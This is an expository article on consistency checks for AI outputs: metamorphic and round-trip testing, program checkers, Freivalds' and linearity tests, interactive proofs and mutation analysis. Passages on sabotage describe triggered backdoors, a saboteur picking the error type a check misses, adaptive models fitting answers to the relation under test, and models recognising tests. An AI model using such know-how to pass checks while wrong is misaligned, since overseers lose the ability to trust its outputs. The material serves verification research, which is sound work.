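# Consistency checks on AI outputs: what round-trip, paraphrase and metamorphic tests catch and miss

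## How consistency checks work and what they are asked to do

A consistency check tests a system by comparing its outputs with one another, without a known right answer. The tester might translate a text into another language and back, reword a question, or ask two questions whose answers must fit together, and then look for a mismatch. Software engineers developed the method for programs whose results were hard to confirm. Testers now also use it on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce translations, code and answers faster than people can check them.

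### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. The oracle problem is the lack of an oracle, or of one that is practical to use. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes it as a bottleneck for automatic testing, because tools can generate test inputs in bulk but somebody still has to decide whether each result is right.

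A consistency check tries to learn something about an AI output, such as a translation, that the user cannot judge directly. On September 21, 2017, a highway patrol trooper in Kansas named Ryan Wolting pulled over a driver who spoke very little English. Wolting spoke no Spanish, so he typed his questions into Google Translate on his in-car laptop, and the driver read the Spanish off the screen. When Wolting asked to search the car, the driver seemed to say yes, and the search turned up about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. Wolting later testified that he could not verify the translations, though the driver's answers had seemed to fit. The order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* describes a test he could have run on the spot. Google Translate translated "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", and translated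 that back as "Can I find the car". Prosecutors argued that a person who doesn't know Spanish can never tell whether a translation is accurate, even when it comes from a live interpreter. In June 2018 the court suppressed the drugs as evidence because the government had not shown that the driver understood what he was agreeing to.

*Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopet* (2019) uses the term *outbound translation* for the trooper's situation, in which an author is responsible for a message in a language he cannot read. People in this situation commonly translate the message back into their own language.

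More often an oracle exists but is impractical to use. The court had two professional interpreters, but only months after the event. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) covers operator manuals for farm machinery that the manufacturer publishes in 16 to 26 languages each. A manual in 20 languages may need 20 reviewers, each able to read one of the languages and understand the machine, and the manufacturer rarely has them. Testing a language model is harder still. Failures can be rare and can depend on the exact wording of a question, so testers often need millions of inputs to be confident in the results (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). Many of those inputs have several acceptable answers, and human labellers may disagree about which ones are.

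### Metamorphic relations

Testers who don't know the correct output can still check a program by using relations that hold between correct answers. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a program that computes sines. Few people can say offhand whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12). But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and check whether the results agree.

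That identity is a metamorphic relation: a rule under which, if inputs are related in one way, the correct outputs must be related in another. Write f for the function that a faultless system would compute. A relation between two inputs then has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs (here x₂ = π − x₁) and Rₒ the relation between the outputs (here equality). The relation is a fact about f. To test an actual program P, one puts P's outputs in place of f's and sees whether Rₒ still holds.

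Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), who introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing*, worked through a program that finds the shortest route between two points of a network. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a source input. In their example this was the route from c to a, for which the program returned a length of 34, by way of d and b. On a large network nobody could easily say whether a shorter route exists.
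2. Make a follow-up input from it by a fixed rule, in this case by swapping the two ends.
3. Run the program on both inputs.
4. Compare the outputs. If every link can be travelled both ways, the two lengths must be equal.

Chen and colleagues had deliberately altered the program so that it overwrote the best distance found so far with the latest one instead of keeping the smaller of the two. The swapped query, together with separate queries for the stretches from c to b and from b to a (whose lengths must add up to 34), could expose this fault. They reasoned that the faulty program would "most likely" go wrong differently when it started from the other end. If it had returned the same wrong length from both ends, the swap would not have revealed the fault.

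A metamorphic relation can be more complex than equality between two outputs. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for matrix multiplication, A×B + A×C = A×(B + C), which uses two source inputs and one follow-up input. It also describes relations in which the tester needs the first output to build the follow-up input, as in a round trip.

In a round-trip test, the tester applies a transformation and then its inverse, and compares the result with the original. For example, a contract translated from English into Spanish and back must still mean the same thing. The forward step, here English to Spanish, usually produces the text that somebody wants to verify, which the backward step takes as its input.

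Paraphrase invariance means that rewording an input without changing its meaning should not change the answer. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" must get the same answer. The third family consists of logical relations. A statement and its negation cannot both be true (negation); the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a (symmetry); and adding a keyword to a web search cannot increase the number of results (ordering). Segura and colleagues tried the search relation on Google, and it held, with about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". Language tasks have logical relations too. If a model infers from a sentence that one person is another's employer, swapping the two names must reverse the relation. Terragni's group reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks.

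The basic idea is older than the name. Before 1998, as Segura and colleagues recount, testers of numerical programs already checked identities such as P(x) = P(x₁) + P(x₂), with x the sum of x₁ and x₂. Metamorphic testing extended this from identities to relations of any kind. Chen and colleagues also had a particular use in mind: testers usually threw away the test cases that a program passed, and these could serve as raw material for further tests. Two years later Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, published a tool for what programmers now call property-based testing, in which the programmer writes down general laws and the tool tries each one on a hundred random inputs. Their opening example was a function that reverses a list, with three laws:

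- reversing a one-item list changes nothing;
- reversing two joined lists gives the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first;
- reversing any list twice gives back the original.

Only the correct function satisfies both of the first two laws. The third, a round trip, is much weaker. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) notes that a "reverse" function that returns every list unchanged would pass it on all hundred inputs, whereas a single ordinary test that expects [3, 2, 1] from [1, 2, 3] would catch the fault. How much a check can find therefore depends heavily on the choice of relation, and for some relations one can prove which errors they will always miss.

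### Violations, false alarms and passes

A violation is a case where the required relation between the outputs does not hold. If the relation holds for all correct outputs, a violation means that at least one output is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. In the Kansas case, both translations were wrong. *Buscar* means "look for", but the trooper wanted to look inside the car, and "find" is a poor translation of *buscar*. A trooper who saw "Can I find the car" on the screen would have had good reason to stop and rephrase, but he could not have told whether the Spanish was bad or only the English translated back from it.

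The argument also requires an exact relation, and many relations are only roughly true. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative, where "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" must get the same label. That relation holds with three labels, but on a scale of one to five stars it would be false, and a system that rated both sentences correctly would violate it. Malformed inputs can also make correct code fail a test. When Hughes planted a bug in the function that inserts entries into a sorted tree, the tests for deleting entries and merging trees failed too, although both of those functions were correct, because the test generator had built their input trees with the faulty insert function. A violation is a false alarm if the system,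 or the part of it under test, made no error.

The fourth step needs a comparator, a way of deciding whether two outputs count as equivalent. Route lengths can be tested for equality, but text needs something looser, such as a count of shared character sequences, a similarity score from another language model, or a human reader. Terragni, whose group used a similarity score, observes that the score in effect "becomes part of the oracle", so the comparator's errors become errors of the check. When the group reviewed 937 violations by hand, about 62% were genuine. Human readers also face hard cases. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), physicians compared hospital discharge instructions with versions that Google Translate had translated into Chinese and back. One sentence told a patient about losing consciousness "after getting an IV placed" and came back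 as "after the vein injection". To compare the two, the physician had to make a medical judgement about whether they described the same event. Automatic rules fail on much smaller differences. Oksanen made 432 harmless edits to translated manuals, such as replacing a decimal point with a comma, and had a model translate the edited passages back into English. Rules that compared numbers, units and key words with the English original flagged 26% of the edits.

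Language models are harder to test this way because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, sometimes even at settings meant to prevent it. If a question has exactly one right answer, two different answers still mean that at least one is wrong, but the tester can't tell from those answers alone whether the rewording caused the difference. For tasks with many acceptable outputs, equality is the wrong relation to test. Barr and colleagues describe statistical versions of the method for systems whose outputs vary between runs.

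Passing a consistency check does not prove that an output is correct. Chen and colleagues wrote of an older technique, the program checker, that a rejected output is definitely wrong while an accepted one may still be wrong. The same holds for metamorphic relations. Two correct outputs satisfy the relation, but so do two wrong outputs that happen to match, and so does a wrong output that the back leg of a round trip repairs. An undetectable error is a wrong output that satisfies the relation under test. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct output, and sound if every output it accepts is correct. A consistency check with an exact relation and an exact comparator is complete but hardly ever sound.

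Back-translation can hide an error by repairing it, as happened with Oksanen's manuals. He weakened obligations in the translations, changing "must" to "should", and had a small language model translate the passages back into English. Before further training, the model's output revealed the weakened wording in 94% of cases. After training on the manufacturer's own manuals, it did so in 30%, mostly because the model had learned how such sentences are normally worded in English and restored the "must".

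The value of a pass depends on figures like these. Suppose that one translated obligation in ten is weakened and that the check accepts every sound one. If the check catches 94% of the weakened ones, an obligation that passes has a 0.7% chance of being weakened. If it catches 30%, the chance is 7.2%, only slightly below the original 10%. The reader sees a matching back-translation in both cases and can't tell which case applies without a measured catch rate.

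### Ranking systems, judging one output, catching a saboteur

People use these checks for three purposes. One is to rank systems, for example to find which of several translation programs is best on average. Another is to judge a single output, as the physicians did when they decided whether to give a particular Chinese sentence to a patient who reads only Chinese. The third is to catch sabotage, where a system produces wrong outputs on purpose or a person has tampered with it so that it does. Evidence that a check works well for one of these purposes is weak evidence about how well it works for the others.

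Ranking systems is the use that best tolerates errors in individual scores, because averaging reduces random error. Suppose two translation systems differ in true quality by one point, and each sentence's round-trip score has a random error of about ten points. The better system scores higher about 53% of the time when each is tested on a single sentence, and about 99% of the time when scores are averaged over a thousand sentences. The same score can therefore be a good measure at the system level (which system is better on average) and nearly worthless at the output level (whether this output is right). In the research that Oksanen reviews, round-trip scores based on meaning agree well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences.

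Averaging does not remove bias. A translation program that returned its English input unchanged would make a perfect round trip, like the idle list-reverser, and would rank first. A milder form of this problem occurred with the manuals. Further training raised the back-translator's score for agreement with the English originals from 80.0 to 84.9 on a standard quality measure. That counts as an improvement in a ranking, but the back-translator had become worse at finding a wrong instruction in a particular manual.

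For single outputs, a consistency check is often useful for deciding which to read first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a round trip to find bad English translations of texts in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. In a sample of 3,000 passages, a reviewer who read the fifth with the worst scores would have found 67.1% of the major errors, though only 23.2% of the passages in that fifth contained one. The reviewer would have read 600 passages, found about 140 major errors and missed nearly 70. The sample also had a larger share of high-risk passages than the full collection, which made the task easier. The scores can help a reviewer with limited time choose what to read, but they can't establish whether any one passage contains a major error.

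Catch rates like these are averages over errors that occurred by accident or that an experimenter spread evenly over several types. With the trained back-translator, Oksanen's check caught 65% of all planted errors but only 30% of weakened obligations, so a saboteur who wanted a dangerous manual to pass would choose to weaken obligations. The catch rate that matters against a saboteur is therefore the one for the type of error the check handles worst. A saboteur who can try the check in advance may find an error that always passes.

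A consistency check that catches sabotage can still miss honest mistakes. Sabotage sometimes depends on a trigger, a feature of the input that switches it on. Rewording the input may remove the trigger, and the model then gives a harmless answer that disagrees with the harmful one. An honest misconception has no trigger to remove, so the model can give the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

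## What can be proved about a system compared with itself

### Program checkers

Theorems about consistency checks go back to the mid-1980s, when the computer scientist Manuel Blum proposed an alternative to proving a whole program correct, which is usually harder than writing it. His idea, as Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues describe it in *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (2007), was to judge correctness one input at a time. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, called a procedure that does this a program checker.

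A program checker C takes three things: a program P that is supposed to compute some function f, an input x, and a confidence level k. It may toss coins, and it may run P on any inputs. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition. For every program P that always halts:

- if P is correct on all inputs, C reports "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ;
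- if P(x) is wrong, C reports "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

With k = 20, the checker C accepts a wrong answer less than once in a million times. If the program P is right on x but wrong on some other input, C may report either "correct" or "buggy", because "buggy" means only that P has a fault somewhere. A report of "correct" applies only to the answer on x.

A checker could meet this definition by running a program already known to be correct and comparing the answers. To exclude that, the definition of a useful checker also requires it to do far less work, apart from its calls to P, than computing f would take. This limit saves time, and it also ensures that the checker is not simply a second program for f. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, points out that a second program for the same task is likely to contain the same mistake as the one under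 test.

### Freivalds' test

The best-known fast check, which predates the definition, tests the product of two matrices. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found it in the 1970s. Suppose a program multiplies A by B and returns C. The tester makes a vector r, setting each entry to 0 or 1 by coin toss, and compares A(Br) with Cr. The tester computes Br first and then multiplies the result by A, so no step multiplies two matrices. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the schoolbook method needs a billion multiplications and the test needs about three million.

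In this example the program got one entry wrong, 51 instead of 50:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    AB = | 19  22 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |        | 43  51 |
```

Two coin tosses can produce four different vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | violation |
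| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | violation |

The test catches this error half the time, and it catches any other wrong matrix at least half the time. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j, and all the coins except the j-th have been flipped. Changing the j-th entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in the row of the wrong entry. The gap therefore cannot be zero for both values, so at least one of the two outcomes reveals the error. A wrong C passes twenty independent rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰.

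This holds for every wrong C, even one a saboteur designed, provided the tester draws r after receiving C. A saboteur who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column undetected.

Freivalds' test checks the program's output using arithmetic the tester does herself, rather than the program's other outputs, and its guarantee depends on that arithmetic being right. For a translation or a legal summary, she usually has nothing comparable, only more outputs from the same system.

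### The linearity test and the missing known value

Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, studied how much those further outputs can reveal. Their linearity test is the standard example. Suppose a program should double its input. To keep the set of inputs finite, let it work only with the last three digits, so that 999 + 1 = 0. The tester draws x and y at random and checks whether

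P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y).

A correct program always passes. A qualified converse also holds, but it is harder to prove. According to lecture notes from MIT, if P differs from every linear function (one that satisfies the equation for all x and y) on more than a chosen fraction of inputs, then enough repetitions of the test will fail it with probability at least 2/3. Passing is therefore evidence that P agrees with *some* linear function on most inputs, though that function may not be the one the programmer intended. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, accordingly measures the test's rejection rate against P's distance from the nearest linear function.

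A program that should return 2x but returns 3x passes every test of whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), because 3x + 3y = 3(x + y). A program with any other slope would also pass, so repeating the test a million times would not reveal the error.

Knowing the correct value at 1 is enough to determine a linear function on whole numbers, because P(5), for example, must equal five times P(1). If the tester knows that P(1) should be 2, a program that returns 3 there must be wrong, and 2x is the only linear function that fits.

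That argument requires P to be linear everywhere, but the test shows only that it is linear nearly everywhere. For example, a program that returns 3x for every input except 1, where it returns 2, gives the known value correctly. It is wrong on 998 of its 1,000 inputs, but only 2,995 of the million possible pairs (x, y) violate the relation, so a tester who tries twenty random pairs will see no violation about 94% of the time.

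The remedy is to use the known value in checks across the whole range of inputs. Warmbrand describes a "neighbour test", which for doubling would check that P(z + 1) = P(z) + 2 at random values of z. The patched program fails this test at 999 of the 1,000 possible values of z.

A program P that passes both tests is right on most inputs, and the tester can use it to get the right answer on any input x, even one where P is always wrong. The tester picks a random r, computes P(x − r) + P(r), repeats this several times and takes the most common result. If P is right on four fifths of its inputs, each call fails one time in five, so the sum is right at least three times in five.

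This works because x − r and r are each completely random on their own, so a fault that affects only a few inputs will rarely affect either. Rewording a question doesn't randomize it in this way, because every version is still about the same fact.

Kompella and Adleman used the same method to build a full program checker for the central step in RSA encryption, which is computing the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m. Their checker first tests that the program P is right for most exponents. It then multiplies the answer under test by P's answer for a random exponent f and compares the result with P's answer for b + f, since aᵇ · aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. A program that returned the square of every correct answer would also satisfy this identity, so the checker also tests P on the exponents 0 and 1, where the right answers are known to be 1 and a.

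### What a relation cannot reject

The 3x program is one case of a general limit. Any relation defines a set of functions that satisfy it on every input. If the relation is exact, the correct function is in that set. A tester who uses only this relation can learn at most that P is in the set too. If P is in the set but isn't the correct function, the tester can't detect any of its errors, however many inputs they try.

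Relations differ greatly in how many functions satisfy them. There are ten billion functions that take a digit from 0 to 9 and return a digit. Only ten of them satisfy the linearity relation, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), when only the last digit of each sum is kept. A relation that groups the ten inputs into five pairs and requires the same answer within each pair, as a paraphrase test does, is satisfied by 100,000. These counts are only a rough guide to how well a check will work, because programs don't fail at random, and a wrong slope is a much more likely bug than a random table of digits.

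Adding relations shrinks the set of functions that pass, but adding invariance relations can never shrink it to the correct function alone. If a model answers every yes-or-no question correctly and we swap "yes" and "no" in all its answers, two wordings of a question that used to get the same right answer now get the same wrong one. The swapped model therefore passes every paraphrase test that the original passes. It also passes negation tests, because a statement and its denial still get opposite answers.

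A richer logical rule can expose the swap. If A is true and B is false, the swapped model labels "A and B" true and A false, which is a contradiction. But logic cannot rule out a false account of the world that is internally consistent. A model could answer that Lyon is the capital of France and that the French parliament meets there without ever contradicting itself. To reject that account, the tester needs at least one fact from outside the model, like P(1) = 2 for the doubling program.

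### From disagreement to an error rate

Although agreement proves little, disagreement proves something definite about how often a system is wrong. Take many pairs of inputs x and x′ that have the same single correct answer, such as a question and its rewording. Let d be the fraction of pairs on which the system's two answers differ. Write e(x) = 1 if the answer to x is wrong and e(x) = 0 if it is right. Two different answers cannot both be right, so for every pair on which the answers differ

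e(x) + e(x′) ≥ 1,

and for every other pair the sum is at least 0. Now average over all the pairs. The average of e(x) + e(x′) must be at least d. If each input appears in equally many pairs, that average is also twice the system's average error rate ε. Hence

ε ≥ d/2.

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions in two wordings each and the answers disagree on 200 of them, so the disagreement rate d is 20%. Each disagreement contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 200 of the 2,000 answers, or 10%, are wrong.

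The true error rate could be much higher. Both answers may be wrong in the 800 pairs that agree, and the model may have given two different wrong answers in the 200 that disagree, so it can lie anywhere from 10% to 100%. For yes-or-no questions the range is 10% to 90%, because exactly one answer in each disagreeing pair must be right. If a system is always wrong but never disagrees with itself, d = 0 and the bound shows only that the error rate is at least zero. For the same reason, a model with 5% disagreement is not necessarily more accurate than one with 20%.

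The condition that each input appears equally often is easy to break. Suppose a tester compares one original question with nine rewordings, and the model gets only the original wrong. All nine pairs disagree, so d = 100%, and a careless use of the formula would give an error rate of at least 50%. In fact one answer in ten is wrong. With several wordings of the same question it is better to count the answers directly. If six out of ten say Paris, three say Lyon and one says Nice, at most six can be right, so at least four are wrong. (Comparing all 45 possible pairs gives d = 60% and a weaker bound of three.)

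False alarms also weaken the bound, because d must count only real disagreements between answers that should match. Terragni's group found that only 62% of reported violations were genuine. At that rate, a reported disagreement rate of 20% means a real rate of 12.4% and a minimum error rate of 6.2%.

The same argument works for relations among more than two outputs, with a larger divisor. A violation of the linearity relation involves three outputs, so the error rate is at least a third of the violation rate. For the program that returned 3x everywhere except at 1, this gives a minimum error rate of about 0.1%, while the actual rate was 99.8%.

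### When a round trip reveals a forward error

In a round trip the two outputs come from different tasks, and the back leg stands between the error and the tester. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had language models edit documents and then undo the edits, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging them again. They set out what must hold for such a test to measure anything. Three of their conditions decide whether an error in the forward leg will show:

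- the forward leg must do real work;
- the back leg must keep different inputs different;
- errors in the two legs must not cancel.

Each can fail even when the task is as simple as doubling a number and halving it again:

| Case | Forward leg | Back leg |
|---|---|---|
| Both legs correct | 7 → 14 | 14 → 7 |
| No work done in either leg | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 |
| Back leg drops the remainder | 7 → 15 | 15 → 7 |
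| Both legs use 3 instead of 2 | 7 → 21 | 21 → 7 |

The tester starts with 7 and gets 7 back in every row, although the forward leg is wrong in three of them.

A language model can fail the first condition by returning the ledger unchanged, both when asked to convert it from dollars to euros and when asked to convert it back. It can also do the work in a way that makes the return trip trivial. If a translator wrote the Spanish underneath the English, translating back would only require deleting the Spanish, however bad it was. For this reason, Laban and colleagues excluded edits that only add to a document. They also had another language model judge 12,409 editing steps, and it found that the models had attempted all or part of the task in 93.8% of them.

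The second condition can fail because of the languages themselves. Spanish has a formal and an informal word for "you", and English has only one. If a bank's letter to a customer is translated into informal Spanish, a competent back-translation will not show the mistake. The back-translation also shouldn't preserve every difference. *Coche* and *auto* both mean "car", and translating them differently would cause false alarms. The back-translation has to keep the differences that matter and drop the rest, which takes some of the same judgement the tester was trying to avoid relying on.

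A hypothetical model illustrates the third condition. It treats the prescription abbreviation "b.i.d.", which means twice a day, as meaning three times a day, so it writes "three times a day" in the patient's leaflet. When asked to turn the leaflet back into a prescription, it writes "b.i.d." again.

Laban and colleagues consider it unlikely that errors in the two legs cancel out, because language models have some randomness in their outputs and do not make errors that systematically undo each other. That is plausible for slips, such as a dropped line or a mistyped figure, but much less so for a mistaken belief, which the same model applies in both directions. They ran each leg in a separate session, which stops the back leg from copying the original out of the conversation but does not remove the belief. They also report that low-scoring documents proved on inspection to be damaged, which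 supports trusting the violations. This does not show how many errors the high scores conceal, and they acknowledge that a high score does not guarantee a good forward edit.

For an exact task, a round trip can be proved to catch every wrong forward output under two assumptions. The back leg must return the original input x when it receives the correct forward output, and it must never give the same result for two different inputs. Any wrong forward output then comes back as something other than x. Both assumptions concern only the back leg, so a tester who can choose it separately should focus her effort on it. A reliable halving program that keeps remainders would have exposed all three faulty forward legs in the table.

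### Programs that adapt to the questions

The guarantees above for program checkers and the linearity test assume that P is a fixed function. P may be wrong in any way, but its answer to an input such as 14 must be the same no matter what the tester asked before.

A program that remembers its earlier answers can pass this test even when it is wrong. Suppose the program should double its input but has returned 30 for the input 10. The tester draws r = 4, asks for P(4) and P(14), and checks that P(10) + P(4) = P(14). A fixed program that is right on most inputs will probably return 8 and 28, and the check fails because 30 + 8 is not 28. A program with a memory can return 8 and then 38. If the tester draws r = 7 next, it can return 14 and then 44. Every check passes because the program computes the second answer in each pair from the relation being tested.

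A language model is adaptive in this sense within a single conversation, since each answer depends on everything before it. Asking each question in a fresh session comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumption, as long as the sessions share no files or notes. Fresh sessions do not protect against a model that recognises a test from a single question. The linearity test avoids this problem by using random inputs, which look the same as ordinary ones. Nobody has a comparable way to draw random questions in English that all bear on the answer being tested.

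Interactive proofs are the branch of theory that deals with adaptive answers. A weak but trustworthy verifier questions a powerful prover, which is trying to convince it of some claim. In the definition that Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, each of the prover's messages may depend on the whole exchange so far. Two requirements apply:

- Completeness: for a true claim, some prover can make the verifier accept with high probability.
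- Soundness: for a false claim, no prover can do so except with low probability.

"No prover" includes provers that remember and plan, so the verifier cannot rely on comparing answers that the prover could have adjusted to agree. It needs questions whose expected answers a cheating prover cannot work out.

Shu and colleagues give a standard example. A prover claims that two networks have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the structures differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one the verifier picked, so the prover has a 50% chance of guessing right. The chance of twenty correct guesses in a row is then about one in a million. Remembering earlier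 rounds doesn't help the prover, because the verifier makes a new secret choice each time.

Another approach is to question two provers that cannot communicate. The verifier asks one a series of questions and asks the other a single question from that series. The prover that receives only "14" cannot tell that its answer must be 38 to match its partner's. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a verifier with isolated provers can check a very large class of claims, and a key step in their proof is a test for functions of several variables that is related to the linearity test. However, isolation only forces the provers to behave like a fixed function, so two copies of the 3x program would still agree on everything.

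### Models that prove their own answers

Researchers have been trying since at least 2020 to bring guarantees of this kind to trained models. A model's accuracy is an average over many inputs, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the one a user cares about. To address this, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that it is correct.

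For example, a model can prove its claim that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6 by supplying the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 2 × 42. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the right-hand side, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger. The model could not have supplied such an equation for 3, because every sum of multiples of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6.

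Amit and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. The first, soundness, is a property of the verifier and holds for every input and every model, even a badly trained or ill-intentioned one. The second is how often the model succeeds in proving a correct answer, which depends on training and holds only on average. If training fails, the user is therefore left with an unproved answer rather than a wrong answer that has passed verification. A consistency check cannot guarantee soundness. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes interactive proofs as a tool for AI safety for a similar reason, since soundness holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

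Unproved answers are still common. Shu and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks in which a model must convince a verifier of a true claim. Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on an average of 62 tasks, including 21 of the 40 that required several rounds of questions. They found that eight of its attempts at those 40 failed even though it had identified the right method. A user who accepted only proved answers would have rejected many true claims.

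The larger obstacle is the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on verifiers that people design by hand for each problem. This is feasible for arithmetic and network problems, where people can define a correct answer exactly. Nobody has written such a definition for whether a Spanish sentence means the same as an English one. Hand-made verifiers can also contain mistakes. In *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?*, Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic (2004) examined checkers from a commercial software library and found a logical error in one meant to confirm the largest possible flow through a network.

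Using a language model as the verifier avoids the need for an exact definition, but the proof of soundness no longer applies. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested this by having one model question another about its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the verifier's decisions to accept or reject were only slightly better than chance, because it lacked the subject knowledge to detect flawed arguments.

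## Planted faults and bug hunts in ordinary software

The theorems establish which errors a relation can never reveal, but not how common those errors are in real programs. To measure this, software testers have planted faults in programs and counted how many a set of relations exposes. They have also run relations on widely used compilers and databases and asked the developers whether the violations are bugs.

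### Mutation analysis

In mutation analysis, a tool makes many copies of a working program and plants one small fault in each, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus. Each altered copy is a mutant, and a test that exposes the fault "kills" the mutant.

Take a function f that returns the larger of two numbers: if a > b it returns a, and otherwise it returns b. Swapping the numbers must not change the result, so f(a, b) = f(b, a). Also, f(a, b) + f(−a, −b) can never be negative, because it equals the larger number minus the smaller. With the inputs 3 and 5, three mutants behave as follows:

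| Version | f(3, 5) and f(5, 3) | f(3, 5) + f(−3, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 and 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| "a > b" becomes "a < b" | 3 and 3 | 3 − 5 = −2 (violation) |
| "return b" becomes "return a" | 3 and 5 (violation) | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| "a > b" becomes "a ≥ b" | 5 and 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Only the sum relation exposes the mutant that returns the smaller number, and only the swap relation exposes the one that always returns its first input. Changing > to ≥ never changes the output, because it affects which input is returned only when a and b are equal. No test can kill that mutant, so experimenters try to leave out such "equivalent" mutants. The usual mutation score, as Segura and colleagues define it, is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that are not equivalent. Here each relation scores 50% alone, and together they score 100%.

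### Student relations against an oracle

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, used this method to measure how close metamorphic relations come to a true oracle. They used a tool to plant 4,733 faults in copies of five Java programs, one fault per copy. University students who had never heard of metamorphic testing received three hours of training, then wrote the relations, working alone for up to 90 minutes per program. They produced 99 distinct valid relations in total, and the trainers discarded 11 invalid ones.

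Liu and colleagues compared the relations with two kinds of random testing. In one, the tester has no oracle and notices a fault only if the program crashes. In the other, the tester compares every output with that of the unaltered program, which serves as the oracle. Each method could run the program about a thousand times. Their score places the relations between the two:

M = (faults found by relations − faults found by crashes) / (faults found by the oracle − faults found by crashes).

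A score of 0 means the relations were no better than waiting for a crash, and 1 means they found as many faults as the oracle.

| Program's task | Planted faults | Relations | Score with all relations | Average number needed to score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a point's nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Simplify a state machine | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Pack items into several knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
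| Multiply matrices that are mostly zeros | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Cover a set with a few subsets | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

Scores for single relations varied much more. Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own, but 44 scored below 0.5, including 14 below 0.1. Individual students did better because most had written several relations. In 30 of 51 cases, one student's relations for one program together scored at least 0.9. Every team of four to seven students scored at least 0.95.

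Liu and colleagues conclude that three to six diverse relations can do about as well as an oracle, but that range comes from relations picked at random, and "about as well" means a score of 0.9. They tested diversity separately. Four people with experience of the method sorted the relations into groups of similar ones, and the researchers then drew relations from different groups. This found more faults on average than random picking, and with less variation, in 14 of 20 combinations of sorter and program. The two relations for the larger-number function make the benefit plausible, but it is hard to turn into a rule because sorters disagree about which relations are similar. One sorter divided the 16 relations for the state-machine program into 4 groups, and another divided them into 13.

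Scores above 1, where the relations beat the oracle, arose because the relations generated inputs of their own, some of which triggered faults that the oracle's thousand random inputs did not. On the same inputs, relations can never beat a true oracle, because a valid relation is violated only when at least one output is wrong, and the oracle would reject that output too. The score therefore combines the ability to find an input on which the program fails with the ability to detect the failure. Only the ability to detect failures matters to somebody who already has an output and wants to know whether it is right.

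The experiment also counted a fault as found if a single violation turned up in the whole run. Suppose a mutant gives a wrong output on 100 of the test inputs, and a relation has a 5% chance of exposing each one, independently of the others. The relation will expose the mutant 99.4% of the time but miss about 95 of the 100 wrong outputs. A relation can therefore detect nearly all faulty programs while missing most wrong outputs, and Liu and colleagues measured only the detection of faulty programs.

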